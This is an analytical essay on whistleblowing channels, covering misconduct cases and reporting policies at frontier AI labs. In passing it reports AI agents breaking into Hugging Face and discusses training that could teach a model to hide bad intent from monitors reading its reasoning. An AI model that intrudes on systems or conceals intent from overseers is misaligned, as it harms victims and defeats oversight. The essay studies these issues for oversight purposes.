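Greene, Bonito and colleagues (2011), in *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases*, interviewed 102 university officials who receive misconduct allegations. Forty-two of them had advised someone to go home and think it over before filing an allegation. This advice may have been kind, given the risks of reporting, but the officials worked for the institutions that the allegations would embarrass.

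A misconduct finding can also hurt the guilty scientist's co-authors. Hussinger and Pellens found in *Guilt by Association* (2019) that citations to scientists' earlier work fell by about 8–9%, compared with similar scientists' work, after ORI found one of their past co-authors guilty of misconduct. The Embassy of Good Science's *The Aftermath of Scientific Fraud* also describes serious damage to the careers of supervisors, colleagues and students. A doctoral student who reports a supervisor may therefore lose published work and a reference even if nobody retaliates, so rules against retaliation can't prevent that loss.

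### Stapel and Macchiarini

Diederik Stapel was a well-known social psychologist and a dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He gave students and colleagues data he claimed to have collected in schools and elsewhere, but he had made up much of it. Three junior researchers quietly gathered evidence for months. In August 2011 they took it to the head of their department, who was a friend of Stapel's but passed it to the head of the university. Tilburg suspended Stapel within weeks and appointed a committee under the psycholinguist Willem Levelt. Its final report, *Flawed Science* (2012), written with committees at two other universities, found fraud in 55 of Stapel's papers.

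Scientific American's *C. K. Gunsalus on responsible and prudent whistleblowing* treats this as a case in which the people who heard the complaint were willing to look at the evidence. But Levelt's committee also learned that junior researchers had raised concerns three times before, and that two professors had noticed results that looked too good to be true. Nobody had followed up on any of this. The system worked in 2011 partly because the last group to raise concerns brought better evidence and found a more receptive manager.

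The Karolinska Institute in Sweden recruited Paolo Macchiarini, a star surgeon who implanted plastic windpipes seeded with patients' own stem cells. He operated on three patients at the institute's hospital in 2011 and 2012, and all three later died. In 2014, four doctors who had worked with him complained that his papers described patients as healthier than their medical records showed. They said hospital managers threatened to dismiss them. An investigator confirmed the complaint, but the head of the institute rejected the conclusion.

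Karolinska asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor from another university, to investigate. In May 2015 Gerdin concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct, but three months later Karolinska's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, cleared Macchiarini. The institute reopened the case only after Swedish television broadcast a documentary in January 2016. Hamsten resigned the next month, and Karolinska dismissed Macchiarini in March. In 2023 a Swedish appeals court sentenced Macchiarini to two and a half years in prison for gross assault on the three patients.

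Karolinska's final ruling on the papers, in 2018, also held one of the four complainants responsible for misconduct as a co-author. Insiders often know about false data because they helped write the paper, so reporting it can expose them to punishment. A fair process has to hold them accountable without making it safer for them to stay silent.

The two cases can't show how often universities respond well or badly, since both are famous. But at Karolinska, an outside investigator was not enough because the vice-chancellor could overrule the result. Sweden addressed this in January 2020 by moving decisions on serious research misconduct from universities to a national board. The board still depends on universities to refer cases, although individuals can also report directly.

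### Outsiders who check published work

Many accusations now come from people with no connection to the laboratory they accuse. They look for duplicated images or impossible patterns in data and often post their findings on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers.

*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) reports a test of how much such checks could find. Bik examined 20,621 papers by eye, of which 782 (3.8%) contained improperly duplicated images. At least half of those, or about 390, showed signs of deliberate manipulation. At ten findings a year, ORI would need 39 years to make that many findings. The comparison is loose because the papers came from many countries and one researcher can produce several of them. Still, all of them had passed peer review, and many must have come from universities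 with a reporting procedure.

Outsiders have also forced prominent institutions to act. In January 2024 the British biologist Sholto David published a list of suspect images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a Harvard affiliate. The institute then sought to retract six papers and correct 31. David also sued under the False Claims Act and received a share of a $15 million settlement in 2025.

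In 2021, three academics who run the blog *Data Colada* gave Harvard Business School evidence that someone had altered data in papers by Francesca Gino, a professor there. Harvard investigated, concluded that Gino had committed misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies any wrongdoing. Zoé Ziani, then a doctoral student elsewhere, was the first to suspect a problem. She says her advisers pressed her to drop her criticism of Gino's work.

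Nobody has a reliable count of how often outsiders find problems before institutions do. Retraction notices often cite a university's investigation but omit what prompted it. Universities are still essential because they hold the original records. The Transmitter's *University probe leads to retraction of four neural tube studies* (2026) reports a case from October 2026 in which the University of Maryland's internal investigation found duplicated images and other problems with the data.

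The Online Ethics Center's argument is now too strong, because outside checkers uncover some misconduct without an insider's help. But they can examine only what a laboratory publishes, and they are best at catching careless fraud. If a researcher invents plausible numbers for an experiment that never took place, outside checkers may find nothing wrong, while a colleague might notice that nobody booked the equipment.

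## How frontier AI labs differ from the companies studied

Staff at frontier AI labs often know things that outsiders can't check, such as a worrying safety test result on an unreleased model. Like many companies in the hotline studies, the leading labs have investors, revenue targets and, in some cases, thousands of employees. But compared with those companies, fewer people at a lab may know about a given risk, staff have more money tied up in the company, and safety concerns are more often about a disputed judgment instead of a broken rule.

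### Size and ownership

Anthropic is no longer a small company. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the cost per worker at $107,000 a month, which implies about 5,300 employees ($1.7 billion ÷ 3 ÷ $107,000). That would put Anthropic in the largest size group in ASIC's study. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026), but that figure is a poor guide to the size of the whole company.

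Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). OpenAI is still private, but it is preparing to list and reportedly wants staff to concentrate on short-term revenue (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). xAI belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

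The last column of the table draws on *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders and campaigns for labs to publish their policies.

| Lab | Ownership | Published policy on internal reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework only |
| OpenAI | Private, preparing to list | Yes, for misconduct and safety concerns |
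| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | None by January 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | None by January 2026 |
| Meta | Listed company | None by January 2026 |

Anthropic's board is unusual. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before listing, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board, and the president, Daniela Amodei, chairs it.

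An employee who wants to complain about the founders can therefore reach directors whom the founders did not choose, which nobody at Theranos could do by 2014. This protection is limited because the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz also describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If so, the directors it elects might need technical help to judge a warning about a model.

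OpenAI's board has an audit committee and a Safety and Security Committee. Its large investors include two of its suppliers, Amazon and NVIDIA. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from NVIDIA and SoftBank.

Now that Anthropic is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on accounting complaints applies to it. Anthropic describes itself in its filing as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some Nasdaq rules, such as the requirement for a majority of independent directors, but not from this one. The same rule will apply to OpenAI if it lists. But the rule is about accounting, so it doesn't help a tester who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon. Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on retaliation might protect the tester if the company had misled its shareholders about that danger.

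### Secrecy, shares and mission

The number of people who know about a particular problem matters more than headcount. Anthropic's (2026) web page about its safety framework lists security plans from October 2024, which the company calls non-binding, including several levels of clearance, role-based permissions, and separate compartments for sensitive material such as training techniques. Leaving such material open to everyone would be careless, because thieves and foreign governments want it. But restricting access also means that fewer employees can notice a problem or compare notes about it.

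Labs don't publish how many people see the results of a given test. Suppose each person who sees a worrying result has a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 98.5% with 40 witnesses and 34% with four, regardless of how many other people work at the company.

Anthropic has opened some of this work to outsiders. Since April 2026 the trust has had the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz says the company will also accept outside evaluators working on its premises. An outside reviewer with access to the records might find a problem that no employee reports.

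Confidentiality rules also limit where employees can take a concern. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists leaking to the media as misconduct, along with taking documents outside the company's systems unless the law protects doing so. The same channel therefore receives warnings about unsafe models and reports about colleagues who spoke to a journalist. The policy lets staff report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. According to AIWI, OpenAI published an earlier version in 2024 after an outcry over agreements that stopped people from criticising the company.

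AI staff have far more money at stake than most of the employees in the earlier studies. Kabir's figure for Anthropic works out at about $1.3 million per worker a year. Ingham puts the cost of OpenAI's British staff at about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards. Suppose a hypothetical engineer would lose $3 million in shares if dismissed before they vest. If reporting raises the chance of dismissal by five percentage points, the expected loss is $150,000. The False Claims Act whistleblowers whom Dey and colleagues studied would take more than 20 years to lose that much income.

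Shares can also make employees more independent. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee with $4 million in shares could have raised $400,000, about as much as Tyler Shultz's parents spent on lawyers. But colleagues who still hold most of their shares may resent someone whose warning lowers the price.

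The effect of a lab's mission on reporting is harder to measure than the effect of money. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity". Employees who joined to prevent a disaster have a strong reason to report a danger. But they may also keep quiet for the same reason, if they believe a public scandal would help a less careful rival. None of the corporate studies separated these two effects.

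### Broken rules and disputed judgments

Corporate hotlines mostly handle breaches of well-known rules, such as those against theft and harassment. An investigator may struggle to find out what happened, but usually knows what would count as wrongdoing. In AI safety, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether anything is wrong.

A safety framework is a lab's written commitments on testing and controlling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The table uses examples that Anthropic disclosed itself. The first three come from a review of its first year under the policy.

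| What happened | What someone could dispute | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline | Whether it broke a rule | Compare the dates |
| It changed a test that the framework specified without amending the framework | What an ambiguous clause required | Decide how to read the clause |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Whether the results understated the danger | Repeat the tests with those techniques |
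| It decided that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research | Whether the evidence was good enough | Ask experts, who may disagree |

Anthropic concluded that the first three cases posed minimal risk. It admitted that ruling out the threshold in the last row had become harder and that doing so relied on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". An investigator could easily uphold a complaint about the missed deadline. A complaint about Claude Opus 4.6 might be reasonable but never be proved or disproved, so a substantiation rate would mean little for such reports.

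Some concerns raised at ordinary companies are also matters of judgment. Sherron Watkins questioned accounting that Enron's auditors had approved, and hospital staff use hotlines to raise doubts about the quality of care. But accountants and doctors have professional standards that their employer did not write, whereas AI labs write most of their own commitments and can change them.

Anthropic has issued at least nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. One of the changes in April clarified that an ambiguous sentence referred to AI doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. An employee who reported a breach in March based on the productivity reading would have acted in good faith and been wrong only because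 the wording was unclear.

### Anthropic's channel

Anthropic gave staff a policy on reporting breaches of the framework in February 2026 and published the policy in March. Under it, a tester who believes that a risk report left out a bad result can ask informally whether the omission would be a violation. Anthropic doesn't count an informal conversation as a report.

At Anthropic, a formal report goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework. The tester can instead report anonymously through an outside platform, which is NAVEX, according to AIWI. The board receives quarterly updates.

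The Responsible Scaling Officer is likely to understand the complaint, which a general compliance officer might not. But the officer may have taken part in the decision the tester is challenging. Enron made a similar mistake when it asked a law firm to review deals the firm had worked on. The February version of the policy added other reporting channels. These help only if the tester can choose one that bypasses the officer and the officer can't close the case.

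Letting staff ask questions without accusing anyone is sensible, since many doubts about a framework turn out to be misunderstandings. But if 20 employees ask informally about the same missing result and one files a report, the quarterly update to directors may show a single case. Directors could also ask for a count of the informal questions, without names.

The policy covers only breaches of the framework. AIWI notes that Anthropic has not published its policies on other misconduct, and that outside research partners and evaluators seem able to use the channel. For safety concerns, Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* also list an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting improvements. An employee who thinks the framework is too weak has no breach to report and would have to use the forum or talk to a manager.

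### OpenAI's channel

OpenAI's policy, dated 12 January 2026, treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and checks the proposed investigators for conflicts of interest. An investigator then gathers documents, interviews people and takes the findings to a manager, who agrees the outcome. The reporter normally gets an update within 30 days. In cases such as harassment or retaliation, someone may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

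When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts on the subject to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. The team may conclude that they are, or take the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this process is "not considered a formal investigation". Anonymous reporters learn when the review has ended.

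There is a good argument for this approach. If two teams disagree about how dangerous a model is, an investigator looking for a culprit would find none and might frighten people out of disagreeing. Checking that the decision-makers have heard the objection is more useful. But the review tests how OpenAI reached a decision, so a bad decision can pass. Theranos could have passed such a review, because Holmes and Balwani were entitled to decide and had Shultz's email.

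The boundary between misconduct reports and safety concerns is also unclear. OpenAI counts an *intentional* violation of its safety policies as misconduct but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, as an example of a safety concern. Suppose a team releases a model before finishing a required test. Investigators should collect documents and interview the team if it did so deliberately, but the case goes to a review if the team misread the requirement. The person who reports the release probably doesn't know whether it was deliberate, and neither does the compliance team until somebody investigates.

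Under the policy, employees who disagree with a decision should also consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, sound reasoning and a meaningful debate. The policy is right that if they did, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong, and this guidance probably prevents some pointless complaints. But in a company full of people who believe in its mission, nearly every decision, even a dangerous one, will seem well intentioned.

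AIWI judged that the new policy significantly or partially addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but it still found no appeal process, no promise to publish results and little detail on how independent the compliance team is. Outside the EU, the policy includes no promise to ask reporters for consent before sharing information that could identify them, though it limits that information to people who need it.

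### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and must have an internal reporting process. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, sets out the main duties:

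- the process must let covered employees report anonymously;
- the company must update the reporter every month; and
- officers and directors must receive the reports, and the company's responses to them, every quarter.

AIWI adds that the company must remind staff of their rights every year and handle reports about senior leaders separately. OpenAI's policy mentions neither requirement, nor the monthly updates or quarterly reports, although the company may do all of these in practice. AIWI describes the monthly updates as covering investigations, but OpenAI's policy says a safety review is not an investigation.

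The quarterly duty could have mattered at Wells Fargo, where directors never saw the number of dismissals. A company that follows the Act must show its directors both the reports and the total.

The Act guarantees the anonymous process only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model. LawAI thinks this definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide. OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict who can use its channel, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company treats all employees as covered.

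The definition of a covered employee matters most when a danger breaks no law. California law already protects any employee who reasonably believes their employer has broken the law and reports it to a manager or the authorities. But only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that is lawful. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Contractors generally have neither protection, although LawAI notes that labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

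SB 53 also turns part of a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a breach of the law. Three of the four examples from Anthropic could in principle become legal questions if they happened now. The fourth, the judgment about Claude Opus 4.6, could become one only if the company had misrepresented it. A company can still change its framework, but it must publish its reasons for any material change.

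Anonymous reporters may be easy to identify. If only a 30-person safety team can use the channel, and five of them worked on the test in question, the company can narrow the search to those five. LawAI points out that the Act does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the reporter, as Barclays' chief executive once tried to do. Employees can use the channel if they report in good faith, but they can sue over retaliation under the Act only if they had "reasonable cause" for their belief.

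The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $10,000 every five seconds. A lawsuit would worry a lab more, because the employee can win damages and the Act makes retaliation easier to prove.

### What staff know and believe about the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and ran an anonymous survey of insiders. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that "a large share" did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or was a trap. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

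AIWI doesn't say how many people took part, how it found them or what share gave each answer. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. The results therefore show that some insiders distrust the channels, but not how many. HR Acuity similarly found that only 56% of American employees knew they could report anonymously, so ignorance of the channel may have little to do with AI.

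The labs could supply better figures. AIWI found that none of the six it rated, including the French company Mistral, publishes the number of reports it receives or their outcomes. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which called on labs to publish their policies because outsiders could hardly assess those policies otherwise.

AIWI advises insiders to consult their own lawyer before reporting a serious concern internally. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure can't show that reporting internally is riskier. If 90% of whistleblowers report internally, they will account for about 90% of retaliation cases even when every route is equally risky. The advice is still reasonable for someone with millions of dollars in shares and a concern that whistleblower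 laws may not cover.

One former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn which employees had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If that happens at any lab, an employee could attract suspicion just by learning how the channel works. The lab could solve this problem by requiring all employees to take the training.

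## What the evidence predicts for hotlines at AI labs

Nobody has published a study of how well a hotline works at a frontier AI lab. The corporate and scientific evidence supports some predictions, but it comes from employers whose secrets, pay and risks differ from those of the labs. The confidence levels below are rough judgements.

### How many reports to expect

At NAVEX's median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a lab with 4,000 employees would log about 66 reports a year. About 32 would concern workplace conduct, and one or two accounting. Other sources imply much lower totals.

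| Source of the rate | Reports per 100 employees | Reports a year at a 4,000-person lab |
|---|---|---|
| NAVEX, all organisations | 1.65 | 66 |
| NAVEX, organisations that log only phone and web reports | 1.06 | 42 |
| Computer companies in Stubben and Welch's data | Under 0.6 | Under 24 |
| ASIC, all companies | 0.22 | 9 |
| Safecall, technology clients | 0.1 | 4 |

A lab that received 20 reports would look quiet beside NAVEX's customers and busy beside Safecall's technology clients.

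Reports about catastrophic risk will be much rarer. Suppose staff who trust the channel file an average of one genuine report a year about a breach of the safety framework. That figure is invented, though Anthropic's review of its first year under its framework did disclose three possible departures from it. If reports arrive independently, the Poisson formula gives the chance of a year without any:

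P(no reports) = e^(−expected number) = e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

Suppose that frightened staff at another lab file only one such report every ten years on average. That lab has a 90% chance of a year without reports. If a director initially thinks the two situations are equally likely, one year without reports should raise their estimate of the chance that staff are frightened to 71% (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.37)), and three such years should raise it to 94%. Both figures are too high if the lab may have had no breaches to report.

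Directors would learn faster by counting something more common, such as informal questions about the framework. If staff normally ask 20 a year, the chance of a year with none is about two in a billion.

### The reporting chain at a lab

The table covers serious safety problems only. Harassment and expense fraud at a lab should look much as they do at other companies.

| Step | Corporate finding | Prediction for labs | Confidence |
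|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Employees often know of wrongdoing that auditors miss | Weakens, because fewer people see each problem | 75% |
| Reported | Fear and futility keep many observers quiet | Carries over to formal reports | 70% |
| Choice of route | People favour an anonymous hotline when their boss is the suspect | Reverses in very small teams | 55% |
| Reaches a competent recipient | Senior people under suspicion often control the response | Carries over, though recipients understand the subject better | 75% |
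| Confirmed | The median organisation upholds 44% of the allegations it decides | Weakens, because many disputes are about judgement | 80% |
| Fixed | Organisations act on most of the reports they uphold | Weakens when the remedy would delay a major release | 65% |

A recent failure at Anthropic shows how hard a problem can be to notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging. Nobody could find the gap later without going back to the raw transcripts. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then had an AI model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests,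 and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. A hotline could have shortened the eleven months only if somebody had known that the filters were off.

Fear should affect AI researchers much as it affects other employees. The studies of unemployment benefits and dismissal law found that people complain more when losing a job costs them less, and that employers behave better when retaliation is expensive. California's SB 53 may not make retaliation expensive enough. Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the Act doesn't specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, so it is uncertain how much an employee could win.

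If only five people knew that a model had failed a test and one of them reported it anonymously, the company would have a 20% chance of identifying the reporter by a random guess. If one of the five had argued against the release, and so seemed four times as likely to have reported it as each of the others, the company would put the chance that this person sent the report at 50% (4 ÷ 8). At least 20 people would have to know to bring the chance of a correct random guess down to 5%.

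The students in Kaplan and Schultz's study tended to prefer the hotline when the boss was the suspect, and they expected anonymity to protect them. A researcher on a five-person team can't expect the same protection, and might prefer to argue openly or resign. Confidence in this prediction is low because people may still value a channel that keeps their name out of the written record.

The people who receive reports at a lab should understand a technical complaint, but they may have made the decision being challenged. In December 2025, Anthropic routed reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, and reports about that officer to the company's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Both were co-founders of the company. Anthropic has since added other routes. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found a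 similar conflict of interest in OpenAI's earlier policy, under which reports went through the legal team that would also defend the company.

Even experts with full access may be unable to confirm a concern. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. A hotline investigator handling an employee's complaint about the same question would be unlikely to reach a firmer conclusion.

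AI labs will probably be quicker to fix reported problems when the fix costs little. Correcting a risk report takes a few days of someone's time. But at Anthropic's recent revenue of about $5.6 billion a month, a delay that reduced revenue by 5% for one month would cost $280 million. Wells Fargo's sales targets also brought in money, and the bank took 12 years to abolish them after its own investigator questioned them.

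### Why hotlines might do better at labs

Many people join frontier labs because they worry about AI, which could make them unusually willing to report a danger. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, describe a researcher who had just quit Anthropic and said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed. But the researcher gave this warning publicly after quitting, while a hotline is meant to collect concerns internally from people who still work there. In Oelrich's survey, people were also more willing to report an imaginary crime than a real one. Safety-minded staff will probably raise more doubts than most corporate employees do (70% confidence), but many of those doubts will never become formal reports.

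The reporters will also be experts. An engineer who can attach the missing test result gives an investigator far more to work with than someone who sends a vague message, so expertise should help a report get through an investigation. But expertise doesn't seem to make people much more likely to file a report. In the survey of NIH-funded scientists by Titus and colleagues, 37% of the incidents they described had gone unreported. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung knew more about Theranos's failed tests than the directors did, but they still couldn't persuade the company.

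Open debate could make many reports unnecessary. If an employee questions a test in an internal chat channel and gets a good answer, nobody needs to open a case. Anthropic allowed some openness of this kind during a 2025 review of its claim that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to commit catastrophic sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company invited staff to volunteer for private interviews so that METR could check the company's answers against theirs. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a very small check. Debate in chat channels also leaves the board without a count of the doubts people raised or a record of what became of them.

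OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. The firings weigh against the argument that a lab won't dismiss people with scarce skills, since a rival would hire them the next day. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, in which the company's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's statement that the company gave him a reason only orally, which was "the way I communicated with METR".

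According to OpenAI's statement in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack. The three deny leaking to the press, and wrote in a joint letter that talk about the firings has made colleagues "afraid to speak" up. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but the employees' rare skills did not protect them once the company had decided it no longer trusted them.

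Employees with scarce skills may still be more willing to report because they have less to lose from being fired. Someone who can find an equally good job within a month is in a similar position to a worker with generous unemployment benefits. This probably raises reporting a little (60% confidence), though a new job doesn't replace unvested shares.

### Why hotlines might do worse at labs

Those unvested shares are a serious obstacle to reporting. If the hypothetical engineer's $3 million in shares vests evenly over four years, the expected loss from reporting falls from $150,000 at the start to $37,500 after three years. New staff, who might question practices that their colleagues no longer notice, would therefore risk the most, unless the lab keeps granting everyone more shares.

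The research that Bigus and Momsen cite linked stock options to less *external* whistleblowing, so it is limited evidence about internal hotlines. An internal report can protect the share price by stopping a problem before outsiders hear of it. Large shareholdings will probably discourage leaks more than they discourage hotline reports (65% confidence).

Loyalty to the mission should similarly deter employees from talking to journalists more than from reporting internally. An employee may fear that a scandal would help a less careful rival, but an internal report causes no scandal. In EY's survey, people who had withheld a concern cited loyalty to the organisation far less often than futility or worry about their careers. Board members who had withheld a concern cited loyalty more often than ordinary employees did, which is more troubling because a lab's directors may believe in its mission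 as strongly as its staff do.

The best-supported danger is that leaders will judge complaints about their own decisions, as happened in most of the six corporate scandals and at Karolinska. SB 53 offers a partial remedy. As Luskin explains, it does not require a company to show a report to an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. But an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and the executive who approved the release would then still receive the complaint.

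Many dangers at a lab also have no outside victim who can complain. A customer can notice a false invoice, but not a worrying result from an unreleased model. Hugging Face was an outside victim, but only because the agents had already got in. In ACFE's fraud study, customers and suppliers gave 32% of the tips. Without those, 29% of the detected frauds would have first come to light through a tip, instead of 43%. Some of the other 14% would have surfaced later in another way, and some might never have surfaced.

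Berger and Lee argue that the threat of an external report makes managers fix problems. This effect may also be weaker at AI labs, where staff may see no regulator comparable to the SEC. A lab has less reason to fix a problem quickly if its staff see nowhere else to take it. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite an AIWI survey in which no respondent from a frontier lab was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch runs AIWI, and the article omits the number of respondents. With only five, the true share who lack confidence could be as low as 55%.

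AI labs will probably hear more informal doubts about safety than other companies do, and deal with minor ones faster. A formal report that challenges a major decision by the founders will probably fare no better than it would elsewhere (70% confidence).

### Why fewer lawsuits would prove little

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits. A lab might see the same pattern because it handled harassment complaints well, which would benefit its staff. But fewer lawsuits would be almost no evidence that the hotline had made a catastrophe less likely.

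A company can learn from lawsuits because it can survive one and change its practices before the next. AI labs can't learn from catastrophes in the same way, because catastrophes are too rare and the first could be too large to recover from. If ten labs each had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there would be a 61% chance of a decade without one. If good hotlines halved the risk, that chance would rise to 78%. Because a decade without a catastrophe would be likely either way, it wouldn't show whether the hotlines had worked.

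The threat of a lawsuit also weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay at most a fifth of it. Its shareholders therefore have too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes, even if they expect a court to hold the company responsible.

Smaller failures would be a better measure, because they happen often enough for a lab to count them. The lab could record how long each fault in its safeguards went unnoticed and who found it. If staff who trust the channel report faults sooner, the typical time should fall from something like the eleven months of Anthropic's filter gap to weeks or days.

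### Detection that doesn't need a volunteer

Labs can also have outsiders look for problems without waiting for an employee to report one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools.

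The 2025 sabotage review is a small example of how direct questions can reveal problems that no one reports to a hotline. METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's step-by-step written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intent. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic also told METR that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. The mistake may have been an honest one that no employee had noticed, in which case even an excellent hotline would have received no report of it.

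Outsiders have to be present early to ask such questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from this conclusion because it wants to do this work and is now one of OpenAI's assessors, but its point about timing is sound.

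Anthropic still controls much of what outsiders may publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of the company's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but removed nothing. For the November assessment of AI research, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions, whereas the public rarely learns anything about a closed hotline case.

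SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. These are fair criticisms of any claim that METR resembles a bank regulator. The same weaknesses are worse in a hotline, because the company usually employs the investigators.

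The shortage of evaluators is harder to address. Six evaluators at a company of about 5,300 people must each keep up with nearly 900 employees, so they need insiders to tell them where to look. Evaluators may also have less legal protection than those insiders. Ganz and Koch report that lawmakers cut whistleblower protection for outside evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute, and warn that confidentiality agreements can stop an evaluator from taking an ignored concern to a regulator.

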